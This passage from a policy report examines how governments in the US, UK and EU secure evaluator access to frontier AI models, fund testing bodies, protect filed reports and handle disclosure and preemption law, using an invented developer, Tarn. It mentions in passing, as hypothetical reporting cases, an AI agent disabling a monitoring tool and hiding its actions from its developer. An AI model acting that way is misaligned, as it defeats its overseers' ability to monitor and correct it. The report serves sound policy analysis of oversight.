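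Such a clause is reasonable if "confidential" means the details of a model's design, but less so if the company can apply the word to a bad test result. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that the companies' trade secrets can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. An evaluator that objects too strongly may not get access to the next model, so readers of a published report can't easily tell how much the evaluator conceded.

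### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. ControlAI also says the government, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, promised to turn UK AISI into a statutory body.

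The King's Speech of July 2024 mentioned legislation on powerful models but included no bill. In 2025 ministers postponed the legislation, reportedly in part to avoid diverging from the new Trump administration, and later to prepare a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

Ministers then gave less direct answers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a minister in the science department, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government gave a similar answer in the Lords that October. But existing regulators mostly oversee the organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and have no general power to examine a model before its release.

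On 7 September 2026 the UK government published an update on AI that listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The same month Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says ControlAI drafted it. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

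Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". The government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even the duty to report incidents might apply only to their victims. On 4 December, giving UK AISI access was still voluntary for developers.

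### Would a legal duty secure access or spoil it?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued for statutory powers on the grounds that voluntary access wasn't providing enough assurance that AI systems were safe. The events of September 2026 strengthen the case. The White House appears to have made a request rather than issued an order, and Anthropic seems to have complied. If British law had required access, Anthropic would have had a legal reason to decline the request.

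A statute could also require the institute to account for its work. In September the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the committee's request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, attributes its access to "trusted relationships". The institute also presents its ability to switch off filters as a benefit of being a trusted partner. Tests at this depth need help from the company's engineers, and a company compelled to give access might provide only what the statute listed.

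A comparison with the EU gives this argument some support. The European Commission can demand access to models under Article 92 of the AI Act but isn't known to have used that power, while UK AISI has tested many of the strongest models without any such power. However, the Commission has had this power only since August, and over time it may obtain access that developers would not grant voluntarily.

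Britain also has less bargaining power than the EU. If Tarn found a British access law too burdensome, it could delay its British release, and the institute might lose access to the model altogether. A law that depended on sales in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had offered it only to American organisations. If the US government had used export controls, Anthropic would have had to obey them regardless of British law.

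The best design is probably a legal minimum for access, with room for companies to give more voluntarily. UK AISI could keep its current agreements and use the legal power only when a company refused. The power would help when a company withheld a model for its own reasons or at another government's request, but it wouldn't protect Britain against an American order to withhold one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

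The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could see much more than most outside testers do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Such an evaluator at Tarn might have noticed the disabled monitoring tool in August, instead of waiting for a system card in October.

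Anthropic chose Accenture to go first, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic will pay for it directly. The two companies also have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, so a harsh report could put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial ties of this kind with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would avoid that conflict.

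Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. New firms may need editorial independence more, since they have less reputation to bargain with. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports but redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

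The companies have also discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but it would let a company learn which tests to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues instead recommend a secure environment in which the company can't see or influence the tests. Another idea is to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare the companies.

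CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in October it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The company had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees afraid to talk, and an embedded evaluator depends heavily on what staff are willing to say.

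No law requires these arrangements, so Anthropic or OpenAI could end them, subject to any notice their contracts require. A company that removed evaluators shortly after a critical report would probably suffer some embarrassment, but it could more quietly narrow their access or decline to renew the contract. Amodei's proposal of 30 November would legally require embedded evaluators, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff, whom a company couldn't dismiss.

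### What an access clause must settle

A law that only required Tarn to "provide access for evaluation" would leave most of these disputes unresolved. The table lists the main questions and one possible answer to each.

| Question | How Tarn could exploit a vague clause | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Share only models that are on sale | Cover every frontier model Tarn uses, including internal ones |
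| When? | Provide the model a day before release | Start when internal deployment begins in July, and provide the final version before the October release |
| How deep? | Offer an ordinary account | Provide reasoning traces and a version without filters as standard; allow further training, weights, logs and interviews when the evaluator explains why it needs them |
| How long? | Let technical problems use up the testing period | Guarantee 20 business days of working access before release, and keep access open afterwards |
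| Who may publish? | Delay the report or remove bad results | Let the evaluator decide its conclusions, let Tarn redact only real secrets, and show officials the full text |
| What if Tarn refuses? | Argue until after the release | Have an independent body decide within days, and count an unjustified refusal against Tarn |

The depth of access is difficult to specify in a statute because testing methods change. If a 2024 law had listed the access evaluators used at the time, it might have left out reasoning traces. Legislators could instead give evaluators a right to any access that Tarn's own safety staff have, and let an agency update the details. Evaluators would still have to justify requests for the most sensitive material, such as weights, and Tarn could offer to run the tests on its own servers.

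The publication clause also has to allow for findings that are dangerous to publish. If the evaluator found a simple way past Tarn's filters, a full description would help attackers. But Tarn shouldn't be able to delete the conclusion that its filters are weak. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. For a frontier model, the law could let the evaluator report the weakness to officials at once, publish its conclusion before the model's release, and withhold the method until Tarn had repaired the filters.

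## Whether governments can use and protect what they receive

A report about a dangerous model is useful only if the officials who receive it can understand it, act on it and keep it from being stolen. Critics of reporting duties doubt that governments can do this. They have good reason to doubt the US federal government as it stands, though Congress could fix most of its weaknesses.

### Who reads the reports

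Several of the federal proposals would give much of the work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some accounts give $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

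If an expert costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people for a year and nothing else. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap, and the main costs are secure computing facilities and people whom AI companies also want to hire. Special hiring rules would let the centre recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap with those companies. Many of the best candidates will have worked for the companies they would be testing, so the centre would need rules on when they must stand aside.

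UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's according to the Associated Press, or almost six times according to Transformer, which counts the loan. Both comparisons imply roughly $80–90 million a year. DSIT reports that the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. In October the British government promised it an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

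The difference seems to affect results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by the American centre. The American centre may have found problems that the companies didn't credit to it or couldn't mention, but on the public evidence the British testers have contributed more.

| Body | Money | Staff | Answers to |
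|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's; no permanent head | Commerce Department, and informally the White House |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million a year before the October increase | Over 100 technical staff | Ministers; due to join the prime minister's office |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9 million offered for outside technical help in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, but few on the most dangerous models | European Commission |
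| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 sets no budget for the work | SB 53 requires no AI specialists | Governor |

California's office is the hardest to judge. It houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so some of its staff have experience with confidential reports of attacks. But a report that an AI agent hid its actions from its developer is different, and SB 53 does not ensure that the person who reads it has studied AI.

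Supporters of reporting duties can reply that a government rarely hires experts for a job that doesn't exist yet. The United States also has only about five frontier developers, so the agency needn't be enormous. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored both the FRONTIER Act and a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. The second bill would provide $20 million. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

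The developers could cover the cost through fees. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers, and in return the agency aims to meet deadlines for its decisions. Five developers paying $20 million each would raise the $100 million, and Tarn's share would be 0.2% of its annual revenue. An agency funded by fees may grow too sympathetic to the companies that pay them. But if Congress made the fee compulsory, a company couldn't withhold payment to punish a critical report, as it can with an auditor it hires.

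### Independence from politicians

CAISI also had problems this year that more money would not have solved. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and the official who oversees the centre became its acting head, according to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

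That month, CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government used export controls against it. Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the decision, which depended on a struggle between senior officials and business leaders with access to the president.

The administration has since moved the centre closer to those decisions. In October it planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention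 and money.

Both sides have a point. The centre's distance from the White House in June protected its findings, but mainly because it made them irrelevant. Britain is also moving its testers closer to the head of government. Computer Weekly reported in July that UK AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the institute's chief technology officer already advises the prime minister on AI. But UK AISI still publishes results, including ones that embarrass developers, so outsiders would have a better chance of noticing if a minister overruled its advice on a model.

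Requiring CAISI to publish its findings would help it more than moving it elsewhere in government. Congress could require it to release a summary of each assessment within a fixed period, such as 60 days, and to tell the relevant committees whenever another official had changed or delayed one. Protecting the director from dismissal would also help, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to do that.

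### When the evaluator misses its deadline

Understaffing causes a more direct problem if a law makes companies wait for an agency's tests. A federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would require the centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed the legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

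The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. If an evaluation took one team six weeks and the centre had two teams, it could complete about 17 evaluations a year. Five developers that each released a model every three to four months would produce 15 to 20 models a year, so the centre might barely keep up on average. But releases are not evenly spaced. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three major models within about three weeks. With two teams, the third model would have had to wait, and under OpenAI's rule it could have been released without any government test.

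A company could exploit this by submitting its most worrying model in a month with many other submissions. The same thing could happen unintentionally, because competitors tend to release models soon after one another.

OpenAI's rule prevents officials from blocking a model indefinitely by never finishing the tests, which would leave the developer with no decision to challenge. The Institute suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. Tarn might then wait 30 days for its evaluation, and another 30 if the centre hadn't finished.

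The extension would work better with conditions. The centre could be required to name the unfinished tests and explain why they mattered, and Tarn could meanwhile offer the model to a small group of vetted customers. If the centre still hadn't finished after 60 days, Tarn could release the model, but both would have to say publicly that the evaluation was incomplete. A determined developer could still outlast a badly funded agency, but it would take longer, and Congress would see how often it happened.

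### What a thief could do with the file

Suppose hackers break into a government computer and copy everything Tarn has filed. The damage depends mostly on what the government asked for.

A list of incidents and dates would embarrass Tarn but give an attacker little. Test results would show which model was worth stealing and for what purpose. A working method of getting past Tarn's filters would be useful immediately. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a general way around safeguards against biological misuse, which gives a rough market price for such methods. A terrorist group might pay far more, but it could also hire someone to look for a new method. The weights, which come without filters and took about $140 million of computing to produce, would be worth much more than any of these.

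Government systems that hold files like these do get breached. In January 2024, hackers got into a US federal system that held chemical plants' risk assessments and security plans. The cybersecurity agency that ran it had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the hackers took any. The law requiring the plants to file these documents had lapsed six months earlier, but the agency still held them.

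Tarn keeps the same information on its own systems, and AI companies have had breaches too. A government copy gives thieves a second target, which matters most if the government's security is worse than Tarn's. The simplest protection is for officials not to keep a copy of the most dangerous material. They could use Tarn's servers to read the details of a filter bypass, and record only their conclusion. The model weights can also stay on those servers.

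Existing laws protect some of the information developers report. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must guard the summaries against unauthorised access. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The EU AI Act requires officials to keep information confidential and to request only data they strictly need. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows up to a year in prison for officials who wilfully disclose confidential business information.

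These rules also make it harder to check whether officials are doing their jobs. If Tarn reported in August that its agent had disabled a monitoring tool, and nobody at the Office read the report until December, the public would probably never know. There is even more secrecy if an agency treats AI safety as a national security matter. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was doing this, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

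Agencies could publish a good deal without helping a thief, such as how many reports they received, how long they took to read them, and how many led to a follow-up question or a visit. An inspector with security clearance could check a sample of the files each year.

Companies' redactions also need to be checked. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting a developer decide what to remove from its public report, using categories broad enough to cover almost anything. The annual audit wouldn't catch an incomplete report because it tests only whether the company followed its own framework. The Institute wants companies to file an unredacted version with a regulator, and it wants somebody to settle disputes about what the public may see. The government would then hold another sensitive file, but most of what companies redact is less dangerous than a method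 for bypassing a model's filters or the model's weights.

### What compliance costs

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would take all companies together about 5,000 hours a year, and expected it to cover no more than 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. At $300 an hour, Tarn would pay about $100,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the computing cost of its training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $100,000 every 80 seconds.

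The estimate covered the time needed to answer the government's questions, not the cost of testing a model. Agencies also have an incentive to underestimate the cost of their own forms. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be $1 million for a company that earns $10 billion.

| Cost to Tarn | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Answering quarterly questions, at the 2024 estimate | $100,000 a year |
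| The same, if the estimate was ten times too low | $1 million a year |
| Moderately deep outside audit | $1 million or more |
| A 30-day delay to a model that would bring in $1 billion a year | About $82 million |

Delay could therefore cost Tarn hundreds of times as much as paperwork, so cost, like competition, is mainly an argument against slow approval rather than reporting.

Smaller firms have a stronger complaint about cost. A $1 million audit is 0.5% of annual revenue for Lind, the invented company that earns $200 million a year, but only 0.01% for Tarn. The Institute compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth because a start-up would have to pay for them just as it is about to join the frontier. Governments can use revenue and spending thresholds to exempt such firms from the expensive duties.

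### Forced disclosure and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually allow laws that make a company give customers plain facts about a product, but are much more suspicious of laws that make it express an opinion on a disputed subject.

The main AI case concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems, covering 12 topics such as who owned the data and whether it included personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets and was too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued (CNA, *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*).

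Bernal thought California's AI training disclosure law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries it requires help people choose between AI models. He found nothing in the law's text to suggest that California was trying to influence the output of xAI's models (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026).

xAI's trade-secret argument failed for lack of evidence. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had talked about the industry in general without showing what was special about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which made the claim harder to believe, Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* observes. His decision was preliminary, so xAI could still produce better evidence and win.

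The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At a hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not announced a decision by 4 December.

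The court's reasoning will matter beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Bernal used an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even a win for California under the intermediate test would give companies grounds to sue.

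A win for California wouldn't settle whether the state can demand risk assessments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California law, which required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court still treated them as forced speech because businesses had to give an opinion on the harm that content might do. Tarn could compare this with having to judge whether its model's answers might help someone make a weapon. The reasoning about customers is also weakest for a model that only Tarn's employees use, since nobody is deciding whether to buy it.

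California's best reply is that SB 53 concerns physical danger from a product, like the rules requiring safety reports on chemicals or aircraft. It doesn't tell Tarn what to conclude, and it lets the company redact trade secrets from what it publishes. Legislators could also reduce the legal risk by asking first for facts, such as which tests a company ran, what the scores were, and when staff began using the model. If a court struck down the duty to give an opinion on the overall risk, officials would still get the evidence to form their own.

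### One federal law or several state laws

Congress can override state laws on AI safety, but the president can't do it alone. In December 2025, the president directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, which leaves the decision to judges.

The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act shows what Congress might do. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the draft would have turned the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into national ones. The draft would also have overridden all of California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on labelling AI-generated images, video and audio. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and victims could still have sued under ordinary product liability law. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed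 it.

Supporters of a single national law argue that a model trained in one state affects all of them, and that a national regulator can get classified intelligence and specialist help that a state emergency agency can't. They also want to spare developers 50 sets of rules. This last argument is fairly weak for reporting. If ten states each required as much reporting as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, Tarn would spend about $1 million a year on it. The argument becomes much stronger if states set safety standards, because one state might require a safeguard that another forbids, or each might insist on its own tests before release.

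The main danger is a gap in oversight between the state and federal systems. In response to OpenAI's June proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could override state laws immediately, while the federal tests and assessors meant to replace them might take years to develop. If assessors took about 18 months to become available, as they might under the July FRONTIER text, half of a three-year override would pass before the federal system worked properly.

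States can also enforce rules if federal officials do nothing. The June draft kept part of this backup by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules and receive companies' confidential filings. That would make it harder for an administration to hide a worrying report, but it could also put copies in 50 more offices, some with weak computer security. States could instead read the most sensitive parts on a federal system that recorded who had opened them.

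Trahan's revised bill would override only less stringent state laws, which would avoid much of the gap if "less stringent" means less demanding in practice. But a court might compare only the texts and find a modest state law less stringent than an ambitious federal one, even if the state law was already in use and the federal one had no staff to apply it. Congress could prevent that by keeping each state duty in force until an inspector outside the Commerce Department confirmed that companies were filing the matching federal reports and that government staff were reading them.
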